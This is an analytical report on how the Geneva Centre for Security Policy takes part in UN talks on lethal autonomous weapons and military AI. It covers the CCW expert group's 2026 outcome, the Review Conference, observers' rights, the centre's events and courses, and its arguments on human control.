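# The Geneva Centre for Security Policy in UN diplomacy on autonomous weapons and military AI

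## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the place of outside organisations in them

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is a foundation in Geneva that trains officials, hosts discreet dialogues and advises on security policy. The Swiss state supports it, and 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva govern it.

Two sets of UN discussions are relevant to the GCSP's work. The older one concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. States still dispute the exact definition, although some already develop and use weapons that can select targets (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, New Vision, 2026). The newer one concerns AI in the military domain, the UN's label for all military uses of AI, including software that supports a commander's decisions. The GCSP is not a state and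 takes no part in the decisions of either discussion, so its role depends on what the rules and customs of the talks allow outsiders to do.

### The treaty and the consensus rule

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols each restrict one category of weapon. It has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A rule on autonomous weapons could become the sixth protocol.

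The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that all the others want. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

### From informal meetings to a rolling text

In 2013 the parties instructed their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page on Digital Watch, the Geneva Internet Platform's online observatory. Meetings followed every year from 2014, and in 2017 the parties turned them into a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which every party may take part. After each session the chair drafts a report and the parties adopt it by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which works for the US Congress.

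The group's most recent mandate, reproduced in full by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), dates from 2023. The group had to reach consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are the parts that an agreement might contain, which is less than a negotiated treaty text. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be a binding protocol, a political declaration or voluntary guidelines. States that want a treaty and states that oppose one could therefore work on the same draft, though this postponed their main disagreement. The mandate also provided for "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", which leaves some room for specialists from outside government.

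Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group from 2024. He used a rolling text, a draft of the elements that he revised after hearing delegations and then presented to them again. Versions appeared in November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

The draft is divided into numbered boxes, the first of which contains the definition. Box IV lists measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete that phrase, arguing in its *Box IV* (2026) that the text should become binding law and that the phrase implies the measures are not legal obligations. Box V deals with responsibility. Its first paragraph says that humans cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and its second refers to a "chain of human command and control", according to the coalition's *Box V* (2026).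 Much of the drafting is based on the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest.

Support for the draft grew as the mandate ran out. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' campaign briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The same briefing gives 130 as the number of countries in favour of a legally binding instrument of some kind. That larger figure reflects a weaker commitment, since a government can want a treaty in principle without accepting this draft as the place to start.

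### The final report of September 2026

The GGE held its last two sessions under this mandate on 2–6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In March delegations went through the rolling text (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The chair circulated a first draft of the final report on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the meeting, he described the first two sections as the usual procedural ones; the elements were in the third, among the conclusions.

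The Reuters article *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September that resistance from the two countries had put an agreement in question. The group did adopt the report, under the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Accounts differ on whether it did so on Friday 4 September or on the Saturday, which a meeting that ran past midnight would explain.

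The group loosened its definition to reach agreement. In November 2024 it had provisionally settled on an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. A later version by the chair, quoted in Sari's (2026) working paper on target selection, had "functionally integrated" components. The final report requires only that the weapons and components be "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operator.

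The chair told delegations that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms that they might interpret differently. Aurel Sari, the legal scholar who wrote the working paper, doubts that the meaning is unchanged in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording. The new wording, "operating together", is a looser test. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the arrangement can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that equipment that is not itself a weapon might count as a component of one, because the definition also depends on what a system can do. States might then have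 to subject it to the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. He finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

Sari considers the report as a whole a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the group managed to formulate a set of elements by consensus. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text does not reflect all the progress made in the group but is enough to start negotiations on. These views are compatible, since the consensus rule had removed a good deal from the draft, but even the United States and Russia had let the rest pass.

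### The General Assembly and the summits

The same states also discuss the subject in the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and no member has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding, but they show how many governments support a position. In resolution 78/241, of December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. A year later, resolution 79/239 took up the wider subject of AI in the military domain and asked for views mainly on uses other than LAWS. Resolution 80/58, of 2025, continued the work on military AI, and informal exchanges on it took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, between the two sessions of the GGE.

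Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The summits' closing documents are political statements that governments can choose whether to endorse.

In autumn 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, returned to autonomous weapons, and on 29 October it voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour, five voted against and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. But the resolution left the matter with the CCW, where two of those five had already shown that they could hold up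 a text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 under a Swiss president, Ambassador Julien Thöni, and had to decide what should follow the GGE's expired mandate.

There were two proposals for negotiations beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots pressed for the one-year deadline and warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would waste everyone's resources.

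Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference, on the Monday, in a dispute over the rights of observers. A clear majority then backed Schialer's plan, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that has not been agreed. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He clearly favours a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about the closed meetings.

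According to Løvold, a "framework protocol" was proposed on Friday afternoon, but nobody seemed able to explain what the term meant when the CCW is itself a framework. Over the following hours, supporters of a treaty went from seeking a protocol to accepting an instrument with a "presumption" of becoming one, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the screen showed a text under which states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

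On Saturday 21 November, the conference adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties are to develop rules by 2028, the Associated Press reported in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, which called only for a set of elements of an instrument. But the parties did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding, and any of them can still block its adoption under the consensus rule. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

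Another route is through Article 8 of the convention itself. According to Stop Killer Robots, it allows a state or group of states to send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text would be just enough. But they may not all support a conference that the United States and Russia might boycott, and even if the conference were convened, it might not produce a treaty.

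### What an outside organisation may do

The term "observer" in the CCW covers states that have not joined the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In the GGE, an organisation that is not a state may attend, speak, submit papers and hold side events, which take place alongside a session and cannot make decisions. It cannot join or block a consensus.

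Within those limits, observers can be quite closely involved in the drafting. On 28 January 2026, five weeks before delegations met, the chair held an online consultation for observers and explained his changes to the rolling text. During the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked from the floor for specific words to be removed from Box IV. Such a proposal has no standing until a government takes it up, but delegates hear it while discussing the same paragraph.

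Written contributions from outside organisations are rarer. Of the five working papers UNODA lists for 2026, two came from non-state bodies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a group called the Human Flag Association. All nine numbered working papers for 2025 came from governments or the chair.

Outside organisations more often hold side events. At the session of August and September 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran four early-morning workshops in which delegates applied the law of armed conflict to realistic battlefield scenarios. In March, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Canada's defence department presented a report on how armed forces buy AI. INHR, which has run a multilateral dialogue since 2018, brought participants from Europe, China, the United States, Russia and India to a lunchtime event in September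 2025. INHR's format, in which a private dialogue feeds into a public event alongside the official talks, is close to the work the GCSP is known for.

An observer's right to speak is less secure than these examples suggest. Before the Review Conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) described it as a long-standing practice to which diplomats expected Russia to object, with the European Union as the most prominent target. Russia objected on the first morning, which disrupted the conference (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Under the consensus rule, one party can therefore hold up the proceedings over whether observers may speak. Some of the bargaining also takes place in private, where observers have no chance to speak. From 28 October Schialer and Thöni consulted Geneva-based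 missions behind closed doors, and the last changes to the November decision were made in a closed meeting.

UNODA lists thirteen side-event entries for the four GGE sessions of 2025 and 2026, and none names the GCSP as an organiser. One entry, a "Geneva Conversation Series" meeting on science, technology and disarmament on 1 September 2025, names no organiser. The GCSP also did not write or co-write any of the numbered working papers from those two years. The lists cover only the official programme, so they would not include a confidential dialogue or a course that the GCSP held elsewhere in Geneva.

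## What the GCSP convenes: side events, workshops, confidential dialogues and courses

The GCSP brings officials and experts together mainly through side events, workshops, confidential dialogues and courses. Normally only the side events appear on the UN's programme for the GGE.

| Format | Who attends | Public or private | What comes out | How it reaches negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side event | Delegates and observers at an official session | Open to those at the session | A panel discussion, sometimes a new publication | Delegates attend or speak between meetings |
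| Workshop | People whom the organiser or a partner invites | Usually closed, though the organiser may publicise it | An exercise, a discussion or a paper | Some participants may be negotiators or advise them |
| Confidential dialogue | Experts, sometimes with officials, from states that disagree | Private | Ideas without names attached, sometimes a paper | Participants brief their capitals, which instruct delegations |
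| Course | Officials, officers and others who enrol or whose employers send them | Public listing, closed classes | Knowledge and contacts | Former participants may later work on the subject |

The formats overlap. UNIDIR's scenario workshops of 2026, for example, ran as side events that any GGE delegate could attend.

Diplomats also classify dialogues by how official they are. Track 1 refers to talks between governments, Track 1.5 to unofficial talks that mix officials and experts, and Track 2 to unofficial talks among experts who report back to their capitals. The GCSP describes its confidential dialogues as Track 2, although officials take part in some of them.

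### Side events

The GCSP had a side event scheduled during the GGE's first session, when the formal talks began. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) lists it as "Lethal Autonomous Weapons", at the Palais des Nations from 8:30 to 9:45 on 15 November 2017, the third day of the session. The entry gives no speakers and shows only what was planned, but it is firm evidence that the GCSP has used side events.

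It is unclear whether the GCSP organised a side event in 2018–2022 or in 2024, so 2017 may not have been the only occasion. The United Nations report on the 2018 talks lists the GCSP among the participating bodies, along with Harvard Law School and the ICT4Peace Foundation. UNODA (2018) refers to separate side-event schedules for that year's two sessions. At least two research groups held events in April. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, which the German foreign office funds, presented a report on human control, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) describes SIPRI's discussion the next day of how states should conduct legal reviews of such weapons.

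UNODA (2023) lists five side events for 2023, none of them organised by the GCSP. The organisers included UNODA, an Oxford institute and Stop Killer Robots. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland held one on unpredictability in autonomous weapons with the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. All of these states except Switzerland were later among the seven that proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. They may have agreed with each other long before the event, but it shows that governments and campaigners were working together well before that proposal.

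Side events in 2025 and 2026 gave outside organisations direct access to negotiators. SIPRI's event on bias in autonomous weapons, on 5 March 2025, had speakers from Panama, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the ICRC, according to UNODA. Two days later, UNIDIR had representatives of the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore comment on its work on the law of armed conflict. The flyer for Stop Killer Robots' *Inflection Point at the CCW* (2026) listed a panel of diplomats only, with the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament director and counsellors from Pakistan and Brazil.

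The GCSP has 55 member states and could probably have put together a similar panel, so its absence from the lists for these two years may reflect a preference for other formats more than a lack of access. The Swiss government has worked with other organisations at the GGE. Its foreign ministry co-organised the 2023 event, and it also co-organised one in 2017 on the constraints of international law, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) by the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law and human rights.

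### Workshops

The GCSP's recent work on autonomous weapons is easier to find in its workshops. In 2025 it held a roundtable with Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher and former US Navy pilot, on what self-driving cars can teach about using AI in weapons. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists this as one of the arms control and disarmament team's three highlights of the year. The comparison is useful because driverless cars already operate among unpredictable people and crash on public roads, whereas armed forces can keep a weapon's failures secret. But the GCSP gives no date, guest list or summary, so it is unclear whether any GGE delegates attended or what they would have learned.

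The same team runs customised workshops for what the GCSP calls the Geneva disarmament community. This is a promising audience because a diplomat posted to Geneva often covers several weapons treaties, so someone who attends a workshop on one may speak for their country on another. However, the subjects listed for 2025 were export controls, nuclear deterrence and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and did not include autonomous weapons.

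Other workshops dealt with AI in security more broadly. At the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, the GCSP and the George C. Marshall Center for Security Studies organised one on the effects of combining AI with synthetic biology and neurotechnology. Fellows from the GCSP's Polymath Initiative, which tries to improve communication between scientists and policymakers, also held a panel there. According to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2024*, the panellists considered existing arms control insufficient for these risks and recommended treaty review mechanisms, dedicated platforms for discussion and joint research centres. In 2025 the GCSP held workshops on AI in counter-terrorism and on defence innovation.

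REAIM gave the GCSP an audience of governments interested in military AI, but it is a separate process from the CCW. A recommendation made at REAIM could influence a delegation in Geneva only if its government chose to take it up.

### The role-play of May 2023

In May 2023, Jean-Marc Rickli, the GCSP's head of global and emerging risks, and Federico Mantellassi, a research and project officer there, led a role-play at the centre. It was part of Geneva Science Diplomacy Week, a programme of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that looks ahead to scientific advances and their consequences for diplomacy. GESDA (2023) published an account of the role-play, which shows in some detail how such a session works.

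They divided the participants into two groups and had the policymakers and scientists play each other's roles. The groups were to discuss a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and the ethics of machines deciding to kill people. They also had to work out whether there was anything to ban and, if so, whether it was the weapon, the system or the payload.

The policymakers playing scientists began with technical questions, such as what geospatial capabilities the weapons would need and what autonomy meant. They also considered a partial ban. At first they all agreed that collateral damage was the main issue. One participant then asked whether states could ensure even minimal transparency about the algorithms and their biases. The same participant expected different weapons to have different degrees of restraint built in.

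This group could not agree on an outcome, but its members shared several concerns, including the lack of accountability in the chain of command and the scale of harm the weapons might cause. They also asked how an autonomous weapon differs from a young soldier without experience or training. The comparison is difficult because an army can discipline or prosecute a soldier who breaks the law, but it is unclear which human should answer for a machine's mistake.

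The scientists playing policymakers quickly turned to politics. They discussed offensive and defensive capabilities and whether the targets would be people or machines. All of them initially favoured a two-tier approach, but they concluded that a ban was impossible. One participant pointed out that human forces can target civilians too, and mentioned the argument that autonomous weapons would reduce collateral damage.

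By the end, most of this group supported regulating indiscriminate weapons and targeting, and the development of autonomous weapons, even where the technology might later pass into civilian use. They also wanted states to register hardware through civilian law. The law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a new rule on them would add something only if it specified when an autonomous weapon counts as indiscriminate.

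In a single morning, the participants ran into two of the GGE's long-standing difficulties. The question of weapon, system or payload resembles the GGE's dispute over which components belong to an autonomous weapon, which was still unsettled in September 2026. The scientists' retreat from a ban resembles what happens when supporters of the two-tier approach have to find wording that opponents of a prohibition will accept. But nobody in the room had instructions from a government, and the session produced no text for delegates to use, so its value lay in what the participants learned about each other's work.

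The GGE also met in Geneva that month, on 15–19 May, but GESDA does not say whether any of the policymakers were delegates. In 2025 the GCSP held another workshop on lethal autonomous weapons for GESDA's science and diplomacy week. This suggests that the GCSP's teaching on these weapons has a regular audience among scientists and policymakers, though not necessarily among negotiators.

### Confidential dialogues

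The GCSP considers its confidential Track 2 dialogues one of its most important contributions to peace and security. It says it uses them where formal channels between governments are absent or suspended.

In 2022, for example, the GCSP and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, started the Conversations on the Future of European Security. Experts from the United States, Europe, Ukraine, Russia and China discussed how their countries might restore some cooperation in Europe. After three years the organisers turned the discussions into the Peace Matrix, a chart of possible ways to reach stability. Experts from both organisations then presented it in the United States and in European capitals including Berlin, London, Kyiv and Moscow. Officials could therefore hear the ideas without meeting their adversaries or committing their governments to anything.

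Three of the GCSP's dialogues have dealt with AI or subjects close to it:

- In 2024 it held an expert roundtable in Geneva on nuclear risk reduction and AI safeguards. The roundtable concerned the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- In 2025 its arms control team supported a dialogue project on AI and nuclear energy.
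- Also in 2025, officials and experts met in Beijing for the China-Europe Cyber Dialogue, which covers digital policy, cyber security and emerging technologies.

The P5 roundtable comes closest to the UN discussions on AI in the military domain, and it concerned the two states whose resistance mattered most in the CCW. But its subject was nuclear risk, whereas the GGE discusses conventional weapons. The project on nuclear energy is even less related to the UN discussions. The Beijing meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than Track 2, because officials took part. Both sides said they wanted to keep using the dialogues to stay in contact.

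A Sino-European working group under the GCSP's security and law team also published two studies in December 2025, one on how states attribute cyber operations under international law and the other on transfers of corporate data. Confidential discussion can therefore lead to public texts that others can criticise, but neither study is about autonomous weapons.

None of the dialogues that the GCSP describes for 2025 is about autonomous weapons either. This is some evidence that it held no regular series on the subject that year. The GCSP keeps participants' names and remarks private, but it often announces a dialogue's existence, topic and location, as it did even for talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan. It would also have had good reason to mention a standing dialogue on autonomous weapons to its donors and member states.

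It is much weaker evidence against a single private meeting. The GCSP's mediation department alone held 25 rounds of dialogue in 2025, with more than 300 participants from 30 countries, and described only some of these rounds. Another possible explanation is the GCSP's own criterion of concentrating on broken channels. States had a working formal channel on autonomous weapons throughout this period, since Russia, the United States and the supporters of a treaty all met in the GGE, so the GCSP might reasonably have put its Track 2 effort elsewhere.

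The effect of a dialogue can be hard to establish, even when the dialogue is well documented. In 2024, participants in a GCSP dialogue recommended removing "bilateral irritants" between the United States and Russia. In February 2025 the two governments agreed to set up a mechanism for dealing with such irritants, and the GCSP suggested that the similar wording might reflect its influence. It could, but diplomats use the word "irritants" routinely, and the two governments could have chosen it on their own.

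INHR's multilateral dialogue is a useful comparison because its connection with the GGE is public. All the speakers at INHR's September 2025 side event had taken part in the dialogue, and they discussed how developments in AI technology and governance affect the group. The United Services Institution of India and the Danish firm Rethink Advisory co-sponsored the event, according to UNODA.

INHR's example shows that an organiser can keep a dialogue private and still bring its participants before negotiators, on a known date and on the subject under negotiation, although it does not show that INHR changed any delegation's position. The GCSP has the contacts and experience to bring participants before negotiators in the same way, but its documented dialogues on AI have no comparable connection with the GGE.

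### Courses

Courses are the GCSP's original activity and still make up much of its work, but few of the ones it describes deal mainly with AI or weapons. The GCSP counted 1,960 people from over 130 countries at its 85 seminars and workshops in 2025.

The most relevant course is *Transformative Technologies and the Future of Global Security*, an annual online course that ran on 30–31 October 2025. Nayef Al-Rodhan, who heads the GCSP's work on the subject, designed and chaired it. His team studies AI together with quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces and other technologies, and argues that new weapons require rethinking the legal and humanitarian rules of war. One participant found the course useful for "formulating national positions" on the security implications of these technologies. GGE delegates have to do similar work, although a two-day course on so many technologies can spend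 only limited time on each.

A course on international disarmament law had 16 participants in 2025. The CCW would be a natural part of such a course, but the GCSP's annual report lists only the title and the number of participants. The European Security Course also covers new technologies, alongside migration and terrorism. It had 23 participants from 22 countries in 2025.

Some of the GCSP's teaching involves AI in ways unrelated to weapons. Its crisis-management courses use AI to run simulations, so participants practise with the technology without necessarily studying how to regulate it. Its cyber training covers AI governance as a concern for leaders who must keep an organisation running.

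Some people in these classes go on to represent governments. In May 2025 the GCSP and the Swiss foreign ministry taught a course on international Geneva to 22 trainees, including 13 diplomats from Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Others come from the armed forces. The GCSP trained future defence attachés in Switzerland, Kenya and Sri Lanka that year, and held courses in Geneva for German staff officers. A course can thus reach future delegates years before a negotiation, or people in the defence ministries that help write their instructions. But the GCSP does not publish how many of its more than 12,000 former participants have worked on autonomous weapons.

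## What the GCSP argues about human control and the right forum

The GCSP also takes positions on the questions that negotiators have to settle. In 2024 it did so in its own name in a general statement to the GGE on 5 March, a written submission to the UN Secretary-General on 24 May and a comment at a consultation for observers on 6 June. Simon Cleobury, who heads its arms control and disarmament work, is the expert named on the statement and one of four contributors to the submission. He was Britain's deputy disarmament ambassador in Geneva from 2017 to 2023.

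GCSP staff also write signed articles. According to a disclaimer on the GCSP's website, the writers speak for themselves, and neither the GCSP nor its governing council necessarily agrees with them. The distinction between the writers' views and the GCSP's matters most on the question of forum, where much of the detailed reasoning comes from signed articles.

### Why the GCSP wants states to define human control

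Human control is the understanding of a weapon's use of force, and power over it, that an agreement might require people to keep. Most governments in the GGE accept that some control is necessary, but they disagree about how much and what kind. The GCSP's argument, which it made in the March statement and developed in the GCSP's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), has four steps:

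1. Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely because they want to decide faster than their adversaries. The people in charge will therefore have less time to understand what a weapon is doing.
2. People tend to trust a machine's suggestions too much, a tendency known as automation bias. It gets worse when the machine is highly autonomous and when people are stressed, overloaded or short of time.
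3. If states promise "human control" without saying what it involves, they can keep the promise by putting a person in exactly this position. The GCSP calls the result nominal human control, meaning oversight that exists on paper but cannot work as a safeguard.
4. Any instrument should therefore say what control requires in practice.

The GCSP considers nominal human control both useless and dangerous, because having a human involved could make a weapon look lawful without preventing its mistakes.

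The GCSP gives mostly second-hand evidence for automation bias. It cites an article on military decision-making by James Johnson and a post on the ICRC's law blog by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, but no experiments with weapon operators. However, its argument assumes only that many people under pressure will defer to a machine. Schwarz's title refers to the "(im)possibility" of meaningful human control, which suggests that for some weapons no definition of such control may be enough. The GCSP allows for this by asking states to work out which characteristics, capabilities and uses put a weapon beyond human control.

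### The test, and an operator with eight seconds

States have argued for years over whether human control should be "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". The GCSP told the GGE that the adjective mattered less than the substance. It said a person must have "the necessary contextual understanding and cognitive and physical capacity" to engage critically with whatever the system suggests or does.

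In a hypothetical case, software picks out vehicles in drone footage and sends each one to an operator, who has eight seconds to approve or reject an attack. The operator can press either button, and so has the physical capacity to intervene. But the screen shows only an image and a confidence score, so the operator lacks contextual understanding of who is in the vehicle and why the software chose it. The operator's cognitive capacity is doubtful from the start, and after two hundred suggestions that all seemed right, a tired person has little reason to question the next one. By the GCSP's test, control is nominal here even though a human approves every attack.

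Besides giving the operator more time, the armed force would have to show the information behind each suggestion instead of only a score, send fewer suggestions, and cancel an attack whenever the operator did not answer. The GCSP wants states to spell out technical requirements and operating limits of this kind.

The GCSP also asked states to consider how they would verify compliance. The invented case shows why this would be hard, because a log of approvals looks the same whether or not the operator thought about them. An inspector would need to know how long each decision took, what the operator could see and how often the operator refused approval. Cleobury also discussed verification in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, written in November 2023 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He wrote that checking how a state uses AI is different from counting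 weapons and requires openness that is hard to achieve when states distrust each other.

Another difficulty is that a strict reading of the test would rule out weapons that many navies consider purely defensive, because a ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile before anyone can assess it. The GCSP could reply that the crew controls the system earlier, when it decides where and when to switch it on, but neither of its 2024 texts settles whether that is enough.

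Other observers proposed rules that would be easier to check than the GCSP's test. At the June consultation, the ICRC suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature and keeping autonomous weapons away from areas with civilians, according to Varella's *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (2024). Stop Killer Robots wanted to limit time, area and types of target, and to ensure that users can understand and predict their weapons. Those proposals mainly restrict the weapon and its surroundings, whereas the GCSP's test describes the state of the person using it. The two approaches could work together, since a weapon confined to a small area for a short time is easier for a person to understand.

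Another objection, a diplomatic one, is that governments can agree on "human control" partly because each reads it differently, so an agreement that defines it precisely may lose support. The GCSP in effect answers that an agreement leaving the term open to different readings would not protect anyone. This is persuasive on safety, but it does not help a chair who needs every party's consent.

### The claim about civilian casualties

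In its March statement, the GCSP disputed some delegations' argument that AI makes attacks more precise and so spares civilians. It said there was "clear evidence" that AI-enabled targeting "does not amount to fewer civilian casualties". If the delegations are right, slowing a system down for human scrutiny could lead to more deaths.

It named no study to support this and referred only in general terms to the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza. The one study it did name, by the Royal United Services Institute in London, was about whether the technology for a basic autonomous weapon is widely available.

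The claim may mean that AI-enabled targeting does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, which a single war with AI targeting and heavy civilian losses would be enough to show. Or it may mean that AI has not reduced deaths below what they would otherwise have been. This is much harder to establish, because civilian deaths also depend on how many targets commanders attack, which munitions they use and how much harm they will accept. A researcher would have to compare similar attacks made with and without AI. The delegations that claimed a benefit would need the same comparison to support that claim.

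The GCSP was more careful in its submission eleven weeks later. It wrote that reporting on two Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, raised questions about automation bias and human control, and did not repeat the claim about casualties. Its main argument does not depend on that claim, because even if AI reduced civilian deaths overall, an operator who approves everything would be no safeguard against the errors that remained.

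### Why target selection belongs in the definition

On 6 June 2024, the GGE's chair asked observers about two draft descriptions of autonomous weapons. Under the first, a system is autonomous if it "can select and engage a target without human intervention". The second covered a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means" for combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator, and did not mention selecting targets. According to Varella, the GCSP stressed that selection is a key component. This fits the first description, although she names only the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and the campaign group Article 36 as expressly supporting it.

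Target selection matters because many ordinary weapons already engage a target by themselves. A guided missile, for example, steers itself to a ship that an officer has chosen. If the missile chooses among several ships, it takes over from the officer a decision that the law expects someone to answer for. The ICRC also warned that the phrase "fully autonomous" would limit regulation to a very small class of weapons.

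Under the chosen wording, nominal human control could exempt a system from the rules meant to prevent control that is only nominal. In the invented case above, the software selects each vehicle but a person approves the attack. Because that approval is a human intervention, the system is arguably not an autonomous weapon, however little the operator understands. Lavender and Gospel raise the same problem, since they propose targets to people. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore miss some of the cases that worry the GCSP most, which is one reason to discuss military AI more widely.

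### The argument for staying in the GGE

In the submission, the GCSP judged possible forums by whether they could produce a legally binding prohibition "ratified by all the major states". It considered the GGE the most realistic route because the major military powers were already taking part and the group had reached some agreement on the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The GCSP thought that at least the prohibition was achievable in the relatively near future. It acknowledged that the consensus rule had so far prevented any meaningful agreement, but it wanted the GGE to have a chance to use its mandate. It thought a parallel process started while the GGE was still working was unlikely to achieve the desired result.

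This approach is attractive in a consensus body because sceptics would give up little by accepting its prohibition. It covers only weapons that nobody can use in accordance with the law of armed conflict, and using those is already unlawful. The prohibition would add an agreed account of which weapons those are, but that is disputed. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots also want to ban systems that target people, while some governments believe they could use such systems lawfully.

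Cleobury had explained the reasoning about consensus in his own name the year before. In the GCSP's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023), he wrote that supporters of a treaty could set up negotiations outside the CCW, but that these would be less effective without militarily significant countries. In his article for RSIS, he called this a common dilemma in arms control, because consensus makes a comprehensive agreement hard to reach, but the key states will probably not join without its protection.

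Cleobury therefore looked for steps that need no treaty. States could declare that humans will always be responsible for decisions to use force. The five permanent members of the Security Council could promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and the Council could endorse the promises in a resolution. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, he suggested that states might voluntarily suspend particular military activities. He conceded that declarations have no mechanism for holding states accountable and that governments can revoke a moratorium at any time.

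### A working group on military AI

In July 2026, Cleobury and Tobias Vestner, the GCSP's director of research and policy advice, argued in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* for a new UN forum. They favoured an open-ended working group, which every UN member state may join. It would cover military AI as a whole, examine specific topics and make recommendations.

Vestner and Cleobury were writing after the June exchanges in Geneva, where most states had wanted a universal UN process. Existing efforts were scattered. Russia had not been invited to the REAIM summits, and the United States had suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI. A single forum would bring discussion of the subject together, and they considered a working group the "most integrative and realistic way forward".

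This is compatible with the GCSP's warning two years earlier against a parallel process. That warning concerned rival treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, while the working group would make recommendations on a wider subject. The GCSP's submission had itself encouraged wider discussion in the General Assembly, proposing an annual First Committee session on military AI and a separate heading for the subject on the committee's agenda. In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly likewise called for "complementarity" between the GGE's work and discussion of military AI. The timing had changed too, because by July 2026 the GGE was weeks from the end of its mandate.

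The two subjects are harder to keep separate in a meeting than in a paper, because human control is central to both. Vestner and Cleobury themselves warned that overlapping processes would make a binding instrument less likely and that diplomats already had too many working groups to attend. The timing was also awkward for states, because the First Committee, which could start a new process, met in October, a month before the Review Conference decided what would follow the GGE.

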